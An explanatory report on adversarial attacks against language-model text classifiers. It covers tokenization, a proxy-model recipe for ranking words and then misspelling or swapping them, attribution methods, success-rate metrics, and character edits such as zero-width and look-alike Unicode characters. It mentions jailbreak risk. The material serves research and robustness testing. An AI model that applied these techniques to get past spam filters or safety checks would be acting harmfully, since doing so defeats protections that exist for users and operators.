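# Small character and word edits against language models, guided by word importance from a proxy model

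## How language models read text and what counts as an attack

A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or following pieces of text. People use these models to answer questions, write, and sort texts into categories, such as positive and negative film reviews. A model's output can change when somebody misspells a word in the input or swaps it for a synonym, even if a human reader would take both versions to mean the same thing. Making such edits on purpose is part of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. Developers use the edits to find weak points, and a spammer could use them to get past a filter.

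An attacker has to decide which words to change. Trying many candidates on a large model is slow and can be expensive, so one approach uses a small model to pick the words before trying the edited text on the large one.

### Tokens

A model does not receive letters or words. A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of one from a fixed list, and the model works on the resulting sequence. Most large models build that list with byte-pair encoding, which *Decoupling the Benefits of Subword Tokenization for Language Model Training* (2026) calls the de facto standard. (Some models work on single bytes instead.)

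*SuperBPE* (2025) describes the procedure. The algorithm takes a sample of text and a target size for the token list. It splits the text at spaces, so that no token spans two words, and starts with each byte as its own token. In plain English text, each byte is one character. The algorithm then counts all pairs of neighbouring tokens, merges the most frequent pair into a new token wherever it occurs, updates the counts and repeats until the list is full. Common words tend to become single tokens, while rare ones stay split into several.

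These pieces are based on how often strings of letters occur, and they often don't match the grammatical parts of a word. *Broken Words, Broken Performance* (Pawar, Apte and colleagues, 2025) reports that one model's tokenizer splits "martial" into "mart" and "ial", while another's splits "unhappiness" into "unh", "app" and "iness". Capitalization can also change the split. Mistral-7B treats "Hollywood" as a single token but splits "hollywood" into "hol", "ly" and "wood", a difference human readers hardly notice. A typo can break up any common word in the same way, which is one plausible reason why changing a single letter can matter so much.

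Bad tokenization is probably not the main reason for errors in general. Pawar and colleagues gave a small model the premise that ostriches put their heads into the sand to avoid the wind. The model wrongly denied that ostriches "bury" their heads in the sand, but answered correctly when "bury", which its tokenizer splits in two, was replaced with "hide". However, the two words also differ in meaning, and "Ostriches" breaks into four tokens in both versions. Across seven tasks and four models, their best measure of bad splitting was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones in 17 of 28 combinations. They treat this as a correlation and call bad tokenization a weak cause of errors.

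### Two ways to get a label

The older way to sort texts is to train a small model for that one job. The standard design is *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Its smaller version has 110 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and a list of 30,000 tokens. The model first learns general language by filling in hidden words. An engineer then adds one output layer and continues the training on labelled examples. This step, called fine-tuning, took at most an hour on a single specialised processor for each result in the paper.

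BERT puts a special marker in front of every text. After the last layer, the position of that marker holds a list of 768 numbers, which serves as a summary of the whole text. The added layer multiplies this summary by a set of weights and produces one score $z_k$ for each label $k$. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

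Suppose a model gives a film review a score of 2 for "negative" and 0 for "positive". The output probabilities are then about 0.88 and 0.12, so the model's answer is "negative". The 0.88 measures how strongly the model favours that label, but the model is not necessarily right 88% of the time. Output probabilities are useful to an attacker because they change before the label does. If an edit lowers 0.88 to 0.60, the answer is still "negative", but the drop shows that the edited word mattered.

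Generative models such as GPT, Claude and Llama have no layer that outputs labels. They compute the probability of each token in their vocabulary coming next, pick one, and continue from there. A user gets a label by asking for it in words. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, calls this zero-shot use if the prompt contains only an instruction, and few-shot use if it also contains worked examples. The model's parameters stay the same in both cases.

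One can still get something like a label probability by comparing how likely the model is to continue with "yes" and with "no". *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021) points out that this comparison is flawed because other ways of saying yes take probability away from the word "yes". Listing the permitted answers in the prompt helps. Users of commercial models often cannot make the comparison, because these services typically return only an answer, or likelihoods that are not comparable across providers (Valdes Gonzalez, 2026, *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*).

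Small models can classify texts very well. On IMDB, a standard collection of film reviews, Valdes Gonzalez measured an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that balances the labels) of 94.8 for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, and 96.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with examples in the prompt. On news topics, RoBERTa scored higher, 94.6 to 91.4. At January 2026 prices, classifying a million film reviews cost about $33 with RoBERTa and $1,175 with Claude, even without examples in the prompt. *State of the Art in Text Classification for South Slavic Languages* (2025) similarly reports that large models matched or beat a fine-tuned classifier on sentiment, but most trailed it on topic and genre. Newer large models may have closed these gaps.

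So a small model can do the same task about as well for a few percent of the price, and its owner can inspect everything inside it. But equal accuracy does not show that it relies on the same words as the large model.

### Adversarial examples and access

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a reference on terminology in this field. In it, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, define an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a model in use misclassify or misbehave. For text, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, use a stricter definition with two conditions. Write $F$ for the model, $X$ for the original text and $X_{\text{adv}}$ for the edited one:

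$$F(X_{\text{adv}}) \neq F(X) \quad\text{and}\quad \text{Sim}(X_{\text{adv}}, X) \geq \epsilon$$

For an edit to count as an attack, the model's answer must change, and the similarity between the original and edited texts must stay above a threshold $\epsilon$. One example is a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." Replacing "contrived situations" with "engineered circumstances" and "totally" with "fully" changed the label that an older type of neural network gave the review, although any human would still read it as negative.

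The similarity condition is necessary because an edit that changes a text's meaning can also change its correct label. If replacing "dull" with "brilliant" changes the model's label, the new label is correct. Software usually computes the similarity score, and people may disagree with it. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) had people rate the substitutions that several attacks made, and estimated that 96% to 99% of the "successful" attacks had failed to preserve the meaning.

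Attacks also differ in how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, as Vassilev and colleagues define it, the attacker knows everything about the system, including its training data and architecture. An attacker who knows the parameters can compute gradients, which show how the output would respond to a tiny change in each part of the input. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs, called queries, and see the outputs. Gray-box attacks fall between the two.

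A "black-box" attacker may see both the model's label and its confidence score, or only the label. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the attacker sees both, so it can tell when an edit lowers the confidence score from 0.88 to 0.60. Other attacks use only the label, so they can't detect the effect of that edit because the label stays the same.

An attacker can instead choose the edits using a proxy model, also called a surrogate or substitute. The attacker has white-box access to the proxy because it is the attacker's own. The attacker then only has to submit the finished text to the target model, whose output the edits are meant to change. An edit transfers if it is chosen on one model and also works on another. Vassilev and colleagues list transfer among the standard methods for black-box attacks.

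### What counts as success

Studies report three different outcomes as a successful attack, and they are easy to mix up.

A **label flip** is a classification that was right before the edit and wrong after it. (NIST uses the similar term "label flipping" for something else, tampering with the labels in a model's training data.)

A **lower score on a task** measures an attack's effect across a whole set of texts instead of on each text. TextFooler, an attack by Jin and colleagues, cut BERT's accuracy on short film reviews from 86.0% to 11.5%. This measure also works for tasks without a fixed set of labels, such as answering questions.

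A **jailbreak** is an input that makes a model answer a request its safety training would normally make it refuse. There is no correct label to check the answer against, so a person or a program has to judge whether it is one the training was meant to prevent.

The usual measure for label flips is the attack success rate. Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, compute it only over texts that the model classified correctly before the edit. With $f$ for the model, $y$ for the correct label and $A(x)$ for the edited version of text $x$:

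$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{number of texts with } f(x) = y \text{ and } f(A(x)) \neq y}{\text{number of texts with } f(x) = y}$$

Suppose a model classifies 1,000 film reviews and gets 700 right. After the reviews are edited, it gets 140 of those 700 wrong, so the attack success rate is 140/700, or 20%. If the other 300 answers stay wrong, accuracy falls by 14 points, from 70% to 56%. But edits can also turn wrong answers into right ones. If 30 of the 300 become right, accuracy falls only to 59%, and the attack success rate is still 20%.

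Some papers use other formulas. *TextDecepter* (2020) defines the success rate as the drop in accuracy, which would be 14% in the example if none of the 300 wrong answers changes. *LimeAttack* (2023) divides all wrong answers after the attack by all texts, which gives 440/1,000, or 44%. The same model and edits thus yield 14%, 20% or 44%, depending on the formula. Under the *LimeAttack* definition, an attack that edited nothing would score 30%, because the model was already wrong on 300 reviews. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning with Adversarial Perturbations for Defending Word Substitution-based Attacks* (2021) counts only correctly classified texts to keep the model's ordinary errors out of the result.

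Jin and colleagues loosely describe their rate as wrong predictions divided by the number of adversarial examples, but their figures fit the formula of Chrabąszcz and colleagues. On one dataset, accuracy fell from 84.3% to 3.5%, a drop of 80.8 points, and 80.8 divided by 84.3 gives the 95.8% they report.

Generative models sometimes decline to classify a text, and *PivotAttack* (2026) leaves those cases out of its success rate. That is defensible, but the model has arguably also failed if an edit stops it from classifying a text.

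An attack's success rate also depends on how many attempts it gets. TextFooler keeps trying replacements on the target model until the label changes or it runs out of words to replace. An attack that chooses its edits on a proxy doesn't get that feedback, so its success rate will tend to be lower even if it chooses words just as well.

These problems are bigger with jailbreaks. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) examine a study that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study generated 392 responses per request for its own method and selected the most promising one, but generated only one for the rival. If each response has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed about 98% of the time. Errors by the judge can also distort comparisons. In one of the paper's examples, two models are equally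 vulnerable, with a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right 80% of the time on both. The measured rates are 60% and 46% because the judge errs in different directions on the two models.

### The recipe in four steps

Chrabąszcz and colleagues, who tested models on Polish text, describe their method as four steps:

1. **Train a proxy model.** Fine-tune a small classifier on labelled examples of the task.
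2. **Rank the words.** Use the proxy to give each word in a text a score for how much it contributes to the output.
3. **Edit the top words.** Misspell them, split them with a space or replace them with related words.
4. **Test the target.** Give the large model the original and the edited texts, and compare its answers.

For the review "a dull film with a good cast", the proxy model might rank "dull" as the most important word. The attacker then swaps two letters to get "a dlul film with a good cast" and tests whether the large model still labels the review negative.

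For this attack to work, the proxy must be good at the task, and its scores must identify the words that affect its answer. The edit must leave the text readable, because a wrong answer on unreadable text means little. The large model must also depend on the same words as the small proxy, and nobody checks this before the last step.

The 2025 study by Chrabąszcz and colleagues made this method known, partly because they presented it as a possible way around the safety mechanisms of large models. They measured whether the edits changed a model's labels on tasks such as rating product reviews and spotting unfair contract terms. They inferred the risk of jailbreaks from the wrong labels, but did not test whether the edits make a model answer a request it would otherwise refuse.

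## Scoring which words matter

To decide which words to edit, an attacker scores each word by how much it contributes to the model's answer. Researchers developed most of these scores to explain a model's answers to people, and a method for computing them is called an attribution method. An attacker can run one on the target model, where every run is a query, or on a proxy model, where a run uses only computing time.

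### Removing or blanking a word

The simplest method is deletion: take the word out, run the model again and see how far the probability of its original answer falls. TextFooler, the attack by Jin and colleagues, uses a version with two cases. Write $F_Y(X)$ for the probability that the model gives label $Y$ on text $X$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ for the text without the word $w$. The importance of $w$ is

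$$I_w = \begin{cases} F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w}) & \text{if the label stays } Y \\[4pt] \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})\big) + \big(F_{\bar Y}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar Y}(X)\big) & \text{if the label changes to } \bar Y \end{cases}$$

Suppose deleting "dull" lowers the probability of "negative" from 0.88 to 0.60. The label stays the same, so the score is the drop, 0.28. If the deletion lowers "negative" to 0.40 instead, "positive" rises from 0.12 to 0.60 and the label changes. The score is then the drop plus the rise, 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96.

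The second case can change the ranking only when there are three or more labels. With two, a deletion that flips the label always causes a larger drop than one that doesn't. For example, a model might label a news article "sport" with probability 0.50, ahead of "business" at 0.30. Deleting one word lowers "sport" to 0.40 and raises "business" to 0.45, so the label flips and the word scores 0.25. Deleting another word lowers "sport" to 0.36 but leaves it in the lead, so that word scores only 0.14.

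Scoring words by deletion takes one model run per word, plus one for the original text. It needs label probabilities, since most single deletions don't change the label. After ranking the words, TextFooler drops common function words such as "the" and "when" from the list, because replacing them would spoil the grammar.

Deletion also shortens the text and shifts every later word. Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, avoid this in an attack called DeepWordBug. They replace the word with "unknown", the symbol that older models used for any word missing from their dictionary, and score the drop:

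$$\text{R1S}(x_i) = F(x_1, \dots, x_i, \dots, x_n) - F(x_1, \dots, \text{unknown}, \dots, x_n)$$

Other proposed scores use only parts of the text. For "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the head score compares the output on "This is definitely my favorite" with the output on "This is definitely my". The tail score compares the output on "favorite restaurant" with the output on "restaurant". A weighted sum of the two scores accounts for the context on both sides of the word.

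None of these scores considers what the attacker will put in the word's place. Ren, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency*, add that information in a method known as PWWS. For each word they compute the saliency $S_i$, which is the drop when "unknown" replaces the word, and $\Delta P_i^*$, the drop that its most damaging synonym causes. The attack edits words in order of

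$$H_i = \frac{e^{S_i}}{\sum_k e^{S_k}} \cdot \Delta P_i^*$$

The exponential weakens the effect of saliency. Suppose "dull" has a saliency of 0.4 and its best synonym lowers the probability by 0.1, while "film" has a saliency of 0 and its best synonym lowers it by 0.2. The saliency weight favours "dull" by a factor of only $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$, but the probability drop for "film" is twice as large, so "film" ranks first. PWWS therefore ranks words mostly by how much their best synonym lowers the probability. It also requires more model queries, because the attacker must test every candidate synonym of every word before making the first edit.

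### Gradients and attention

Somebody who owns the model can avoid running it once per word. Before the first layer, a model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. A forward pass computes the output, and a backward pass then computes the gradient for each of those numbers. Gradient times input multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results:

$$a_i = e_i \cdot \frac{\partial F_Y}{\partial e_i}$$

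Here $e_i$ is the embedding of token $i$. If the slope stayed constant as the embedding shrank to zero, $a_i$ would equal the resulting drop in probability, so the score estimates the effect of a kind of deletion. Scoring every token in the text takes one forward and one backward pass. *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) used this estimate because it picked the same words for removal as trying every deletion did, though on models older than BERT.

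However, a function's slope can vary. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a one-input function that equals its input from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 afterwards. At an input of 2, the output is 1 but the gradient is 0, so gradient times input gives the only input no credit.

Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline $x'$ that stands for "no input" and averages the gradient along the straight line from there to the real input $x$:

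$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 over the second half, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the full change in output. The scores always add up to the difference between the model's output on the input and its output on the baseline, a property called completeness. Software approximates the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, each of which needs a forward and a backward pass. Chrabąszcz and colleagues used 50 steps.

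For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding baseline, although they acknowledge that it matches no real text. They also prove that their method is the only one in its family that treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that the method still depends on assumptions despite such proofs, because each proof fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

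Attention rollout uses no gradients. In each layer of a model like BERT, every position takes in information from the others, and attention weights set the proportions. Each layer also passes its own input along unchanged. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, give the two parts equal weight and multiply the results across the $L$ layers:

$$A_l = 0.5\, W_l + 0.5\, I, \qquad R = A_L A_{L-1} \cdots A_1$$

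$W_l$ is the matrix of attention weights in layer $l$, averaged over the layer's heads, and $I$ is the identity matrix. The product sums over every path from a token to a later position. For a classifier, the scores are the row of $R$ for the marker token from which the model reads its label, and computing them takes only one forward pass.

Rollout's weakness is that it disregards the output probabilities, as *AtMan* (2023) notes, so a word gets the same score whether it supports "negative" or "positive". Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a small model that predicts whether a missing verb is singular or plural. Rollout's rank correlation with scores from replacing each word with "unknown" was 0.71, compared with 0.29 for the last layer's raw attention. On a sentiment classifier, rollout's correlation with gradients was only 0.13, although this could reflect flaws in the gradients as much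 as in rollout.

### Shapley values

Deletion has a problem with words that repeat the same signal. Suppose a model gives a review the label "negative" with these probabilities:

| Words present | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|
| neither "dull" nor "slow" | 0.50 |
| only "dull" | 0.90 |
| only "slow" | 0.90 |
| both | 0.95 |

Deleting either word lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.90, so each scores 0.05. Yet the two together account for 0.45.

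Shapley values, which come from game theory, divide this total among the words. Add the words to the text one at a time in a random order and note how much each raises the probability when it arrives. The average over all orders is the word's score. If "dull" comes first, it adds 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40, and if it comes second, it adds 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05. Its Shapley value is the average, 0.225. The value for "slow" is the same, and the two add up to 0.45. In general, with $N$ for the set of all $n$ words and $v(S)$ for the probability when only the words in $S$ are present,

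$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n - |S| - 1)!}{n!} \big[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \big]$$

The better score for choosing edits depends on how many edits the attacker can make. Deletion scores are accurate for a single edit, since changing either word alone has little effect. An attacker who can make two edits should change both words, but the deletion scores don't show this. Scoring the text again after the first edit would, since "slow" has a deletion score of 0.40 once "dull" is gone, but each new round takes another model run for every remaining word.

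An exact calculation needs a run for every subset of words, which is over a million runs for a 20-word review. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP, a group of methods that estimate Shapley values from fewer runs. Kernel SHAP runs the model on a sample of subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. The regression's coefficients are the estimated Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the model's average output given the words in $S$. To compute this average, they usually assume the missing words are independent of the remaining ones, which is rarely true of a sentence. SHAP can still be slow. *AtMan* puts SHAP and a similar method, LIME, at several hundred thousand forward passes, which is too many for a large model.

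| Method | Access needed | Model runs for $n$ words |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion, or replacement by "unknown" | label probabilities | $n + 1$ |
| PWWS | label probabilities | $n + 1$, plus one per candidate synonym |
| Gradient times input | parameters | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | parameters | 20 to 300 forward and backward passes |
| Attention rollout | attention weights | 1 forward pass |
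| Exact Shapley values | label probabilities | $2^n$ |
| SHAP estimates | label probabilities | depends on the sample size |

### From tokens to words

Deletion can remove a whole word at once. Gradients and attention give a score for each token, and a word may consist of several. Chrabąszcz and colleagues take the mean:

$$\mathcal{I}(W) = \frac{1}{|S(W)|} \sum_{t \in S(W)} a(t)$$

Here $S(W)$ is the set of tokens in the word $W$, and $a(t)$ is the score of token $t$. In *Searching for a Search Method*, Yoo, Morris and colleagues (2020) average gradients over a word's tokens in the same way.

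Averaging token scores prevents a word from ranking high merely because it has many tokens, but can also lower the rank of a word with only one high-scoring token. If "unwatchable" splits into three tokens with scores of 0.30, 0 and 0, its mean is 0.10, and it ranks below a single-token word with a score of 0.15. Summing the scores would rank it above that word. The choice between mean and sum matters most for languages whose words the tokenizer tends to split into many tokens.

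Chrabąszcz and colleagues also leave out punctuation tokens because they want each score to reflect the word's meaning. Otherwise, the full stop in "dull." would count towards the score of "dull". Leaving out punctuation makes the scores a less complete account of the model, which may well use an exclamation mark as evidence of strong feeling, but this matters little to an attacker who only edits words.

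### Do the scores reflect what the model uses?

Attacks edit the top-ranked words because damaging a word the model relies on should damage its answer. This assumes that the scores correctly identify those words. Researchers call scores that do so faithful, and there is a good deal of evidence that many scores are not.

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) test importance scores against chance. They keep the top-scoring 20% of tokens, remove the rest and measure how much of the original probability remains. They repeat this with 50 random token sets of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the top-scoring tokens beat, and it would be about 50% if the scores carried no information.

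They applied this test to attention and gradient scores from seven generative models, none larger than 8 billion parameters, on four English tasks. In 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and score type, the top-scoring tokens did worse than random ones. Most of these cases involved gradient scores, which were often highest for function words at the start of a sentence. In "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", attention scores were highest for "gorgeous" and "seductive", while gradient scores were highest for "a" and "movie".

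But how well the scores do also depends on the test. When Basu and Chakraborty replaced the removed tokens with tokens from other texts instead of closing the gaps, the win rate for one model's attention scores on a reasoning task fell from 86.4% to 42.6%. People can't check the scores by eye either. Basu and Chakraborty compared them with human judgments on one task, and found no detectable correlation between the win rate and how well the top tokens matched the words that humans had marked as relevant.

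More elaborate methods don't reliably avoid these problems. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) compared LIME and integrated gradients with a random search on fine-tuned BERT models. In one test, each method had to find a few words that preserve the model's confidence on their own. The random search beat LIME in 9 of 10 comparisons, but it had the advantage of being able to try up to about 1,000 random sets of words and keep the best one.

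A second test, closer to an attack, compared how well the methods find the words whose removal most lowers the model's confidence. LIME beat the random search in most comparisons, but integrated gradients did badly. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, removing integrated gradients' top words lowered the model's confidence by 34 points on average, compared with 82 for LIME's.

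Mathematical guarantees don't ensure that a scoring method is reliable. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (2026) cites a proof that methods with completeness and linearity, including integrated gradients and SHAP, can do no better than random guessing on some tasks, such as finding misleading features. The proof shows that these methods can fail, but not how often they do on real text.

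Faithfulness has no single definition, a point that *The Attribution Contract* takes from earlier work. A score can only be faithful with respect to a particular question. A doctor who wants to know why a model made a diagnosis needs an account of its reasoning, while an attacker only needs to know which edits will change the answer, so a method that fails the doctor could still serve the attacker. Chrabąszcz and colleagues avoided plain deletion because they considered it unfaithful, and they concede that their own scores may be unfaithful too. Yet SHAP, their final choice, led to the most label flips on their small classifiers, which is the result an attacker wants.

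An attacker uses importance scores only to rank words, so small errors that change the ranking matter more for an attack than for an explanation. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) reports that its own method did worse on ranking-based tests because it spreads importance over many words, so a little noise can change their order.

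### Is a text with missing words a fair test?

Deletion and SHAP both run the model on texts with gaps, which it seldom or never saw in training. Models can behave strangely on such texts, as Feng and colleagues showed by repeatedly removing the least important word for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. The question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" shrank to "did", and the model still gave the right answer, with its confidence up from 0.78 to 0.91. People scored 32 on a measure of correct answers when they saw the shortened questions, compared with 81 for the full ones.

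The rankings were also unstable. In one question, removing one other word that had hardly mattered moved "advertisement" from the most important word to the least important. This is a problem for an attacker who ranks the words once and then edits several of them.

Hase and colleagues accept that when a model's confidence drops after a deletion, the deletion caused the drop, but they question why the model reacts that way. Suppose an engineer trains BERT to judge the sentiment of single words, then measures each word's importance by replacing it with a mask symbol. The symbol never appeared in the sentiment training, so the model's output for it depends largely on accidents such as random initialization. These accidents then affect every importance score.

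For an attacker with a proxy model, this is a serious problem, because the target model has no reason to share the proxy's accidents.

A model's accuracy depends on how words are removed from its input. On short film reviews, BERT lost up to 10 points more accuracy when Hase and colleagues replaced random words with zero embeddings, the usual baseline for integrated gradients, than when they used the mask symbol. As a remedy, they propose also training the model on texts with random words removed. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average but raised it by up to 22.9 points on texts with words removed. An attacker can train a proxy this way, but the target hasn't had that training, so it's unclear whether the better word scores would carry over to it.

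According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), faithful scores must predict the effect of changing the input, and the changes must be of a kind that appeared in the model's training. Removal methods fail the second condition because they leave gaps in the input. Gradients leave no gaps, but they fail the first condition because they describe the effect of a tiny change, and replacing a word is a larger one.

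Unfamiliar input, such as a text with a word removed, is not always a flaw in a test meant to guide an attack. A misspelled word is often unfamiliar too, so a model's reaction to a gap might resemble its reaction to a typo. This argument is weaker for SHAP, because its formula gives texts with most of their words missing as much weight as nearly complete texts, while the attacker will change only a few words.

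### From deleting a word to misspelling it

Even a perfect deletion score measures only the effect of deleting a word, while an attacker misspells the word or swaps it for another. For the word-based models that Gao and colleagues attacked, misspelling a word had nearly the same effect as deleting it, because the models had a fixed dictionary and almost any misspelling turned the word into "unknown".

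A model whose tokens are pieces of words splits "dlul", a misspelling of "dull", into a few unusual fragments, but may still work out the word from these and the context. How much of the meaning survives depends on the word, the typo and the model, and a deletion score doesn't measure this.

The gap between the effect of deleting a word and the effect of editing it is wider with synonyms. Deleting "dull" may greatly lower the probability of "negative", but replacing it with "boring" will probably change little because "boring" carries the same signal. A less important word with an unusual synonym could be a better target. PWWS therefore measures the effect of the actual replacement. Such measurements are easy to make on a proxy, but they show how the proxy reacts to the synonym, and the target model may handle that synonym better.

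An attacker can test whether ranking words by importance helps by making the same edits to randomly chosen words and comparing the success rates. Yoo and colleagues included this control for synonym attacks. Against BERT, ranking raised the success rate by between zero and about 25 percentage points on two sets of reviews.

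## Changing a few characters

The simplest way to damage an important word is to misspell it, because one wrong letter can break a familiar token into several unfamiliar ones.

### Edits and edit distance

*Stumbling Blocks* (2024) lists four basic errors that typists make: insertion, deletion, substitution and transposition (swapping two neighbouring letters). Attackers imitate all four. They can also split a word with a space, or copy the mistakes of scanning software, which sometimes reads "rn" as "m". A keyboard error replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key, so "d" becomes e, s, x, c, f or r.

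Other edits are hard or impossible to see. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, has separate numbers for the Latin "o" and the Cyrillic letter that looks like it, so software treats them as different letters. It also has characters with no width, such as the zero-width space. *Fall of Giants* (2021) identified 24 invisible characters that an attacker could use against text classifiers. In 2018, phishers put such characters into malicious links to get past the security checks of Microsoft's Office 365.

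The usual measure of an edit's size is the edit distance, or Levenshtein distance: the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models*, use the standard recursive definition. Write $S_1$ for the first character of text $S$, $S_{2:}$ for the rest and $|S|$ for its length:

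$$d(S, S') = \begin{cases} |S| & \text{if } S' \text{ is empty} \\ |S'| & \text{if } S \text{ is empty} \\ d(S_{2:}, S'_{2:}) & \text{if } S_1 = S'_1 \\ 1 + \min\{d(S_{2:}, S'_{2:}),\ d(S_{2:}, S'),\ d(S, S'_{2:})\} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the first characters match, they cost nothing. If not, the rule tries a replacement, a deletion and an insertion, and takes the cheapest.

| Edit to "modern" | Result | Edit distance |
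|---|---|---|
| Insert a letter | moddern | 1 |
| Delete a letter | modrn | 1 |
| Hit a neighbouring key | mosern | 1 |
| Swap two letters | moedrn | 2 |
| Split with a space | mod ern | 1 |
| Scanning error | modem | 2 |
| Cyrillic look-alike for "o" | looks the same | 1 |
| One zero-width space | looks the same | 1 |

A swap has an edit distance of 2 because it takes a deletion and an insertion, even though a typist makes it in one slip. The scanning error happens to produce a different English word, which the edit distance doesn't reflect.

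### How one letter breaks a token

Kumar, Makhija and Gupta (2020), in *Noisy Text Data*, printed the output of BERT's tokenizer for part of a film review, "something rather beautiful about human nature", before and after adding keyboard errors:

| Original | Tokens | Mistyped | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| rather | rather | rathee | rat, ##hee |
| nature | nature | natuee | nat, ##ue, ##e |

BERT's tokenizer finds the longest string on its list that the word starts with, cuts it off and repeats the search on what remains. The "##" marks a piece that continues a word. The piece "nat" doesn't suggest nature, and Kumar and colleagues attribute BERT's errors to such misleading pieces. BERT's F1 score on IMDB film reviews fell from 0.93 to 0.79 when they mistyped 5% of all characters, and to 0.51 at 15%. Both rates are high, since even 5% puts a typo in more than a fifth of five-letter words.

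Byte-pair tokenizers have the same problem. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), "assembly" is a single token, but the typo "asssembly" splits into "ass" and "sembly". The token "sembly" is in the vocabulary mainly as a leftover from building longer tokens, so a model rarely sees it in training. However, typos meant to produce such leftovers did little harm to recent models, reducing accuracy by 1.78% for Qwen-3-8B and 0.98% for the larger Qwen-3-32B.

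Some typos leave most of a word's pieces intact. BERT's tokenizer splits "robustness" into "robust" and "ness", and a third "s" at the end only adds one more piece. In *Adv-BERT*, Sun, Hashimoto and colleagues (2020) compared several kinds of typo and found that insertions harmed BERT least and keyboard errors harmed it most. One typo in the word with the largest gradient cut BERT's accuracy on film-review sentences from 92.9% to 69.0%, although the attack could try several typos and keep the most damaging one.

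Edit distance can also count tokens instead of characters. Changing one letter of "nature" to make "natuee" turns a single token into "nat", "ue" and "e". That takes one replacement and two insertions, so the token-edit distance is 3. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) measured this distance for five families of tokenizer in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*. Changing one character altered 2.7 to 3.7 tokens on average, while deleting a whole word altered 1.0 to 1.7.

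If broken tokens cause the errors, a model that reads single characters should cope better with typos. Tao and colleagues tested this with four small models, all trained in the same way to judge how similar two sentences are. With 10% of characters replaced at random, the character-based model kept 70% of its performance, compared with 49% to 55% for the other three.

A broader comparison found a smaller advantage for byte-based models. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 14 language models that differed only in their tokenizers and tested them on simple questions that native speakers had altered in realistic ways. With typos, scanning errors and similar noise in English, the byte-based model lost 14% of its original accuracy, against an average of 15% for all 14 models. In other languages the figures were 18% and 21%. The gap is probably smaller than in Tao and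 colleagues' test because realistic errors damage fewer words than random replacement of every tenth character.

### How models recover a misspelled word

Models can often recover a word from its pieces. In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) split words that are single tokens, such as "cats", into arbitrary pieces, such as "ca" and "ts", and fed these to a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. Every layer of a model updates a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. For more than 80% of the words, the last piece's hidden state at the best layer, about halfway through the model, was closer to the embedding of the whole word than to that of any other token.

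When they put a typo into the word instead, the rate was only about 40%, although 66% of the misspelled words matched in at least one layer. So splitting the word into pieces explains only part of the damage, because pieces that still spell "cats" are easier to reassemble than pieces that spell something else.

Kaplan and colleagues also traced how models reassemble ordinary words split into several tokens. In the first two layers, attention moves information from the earlier tokens to the last one. Later computations then retrieve the whole word, much like a lookup in an internal dictionary. Much of this ability survives even when words are split into single characters. *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness* (2026) fed models such text and found 51% to 97% of the usual word tokens in their hidden states.

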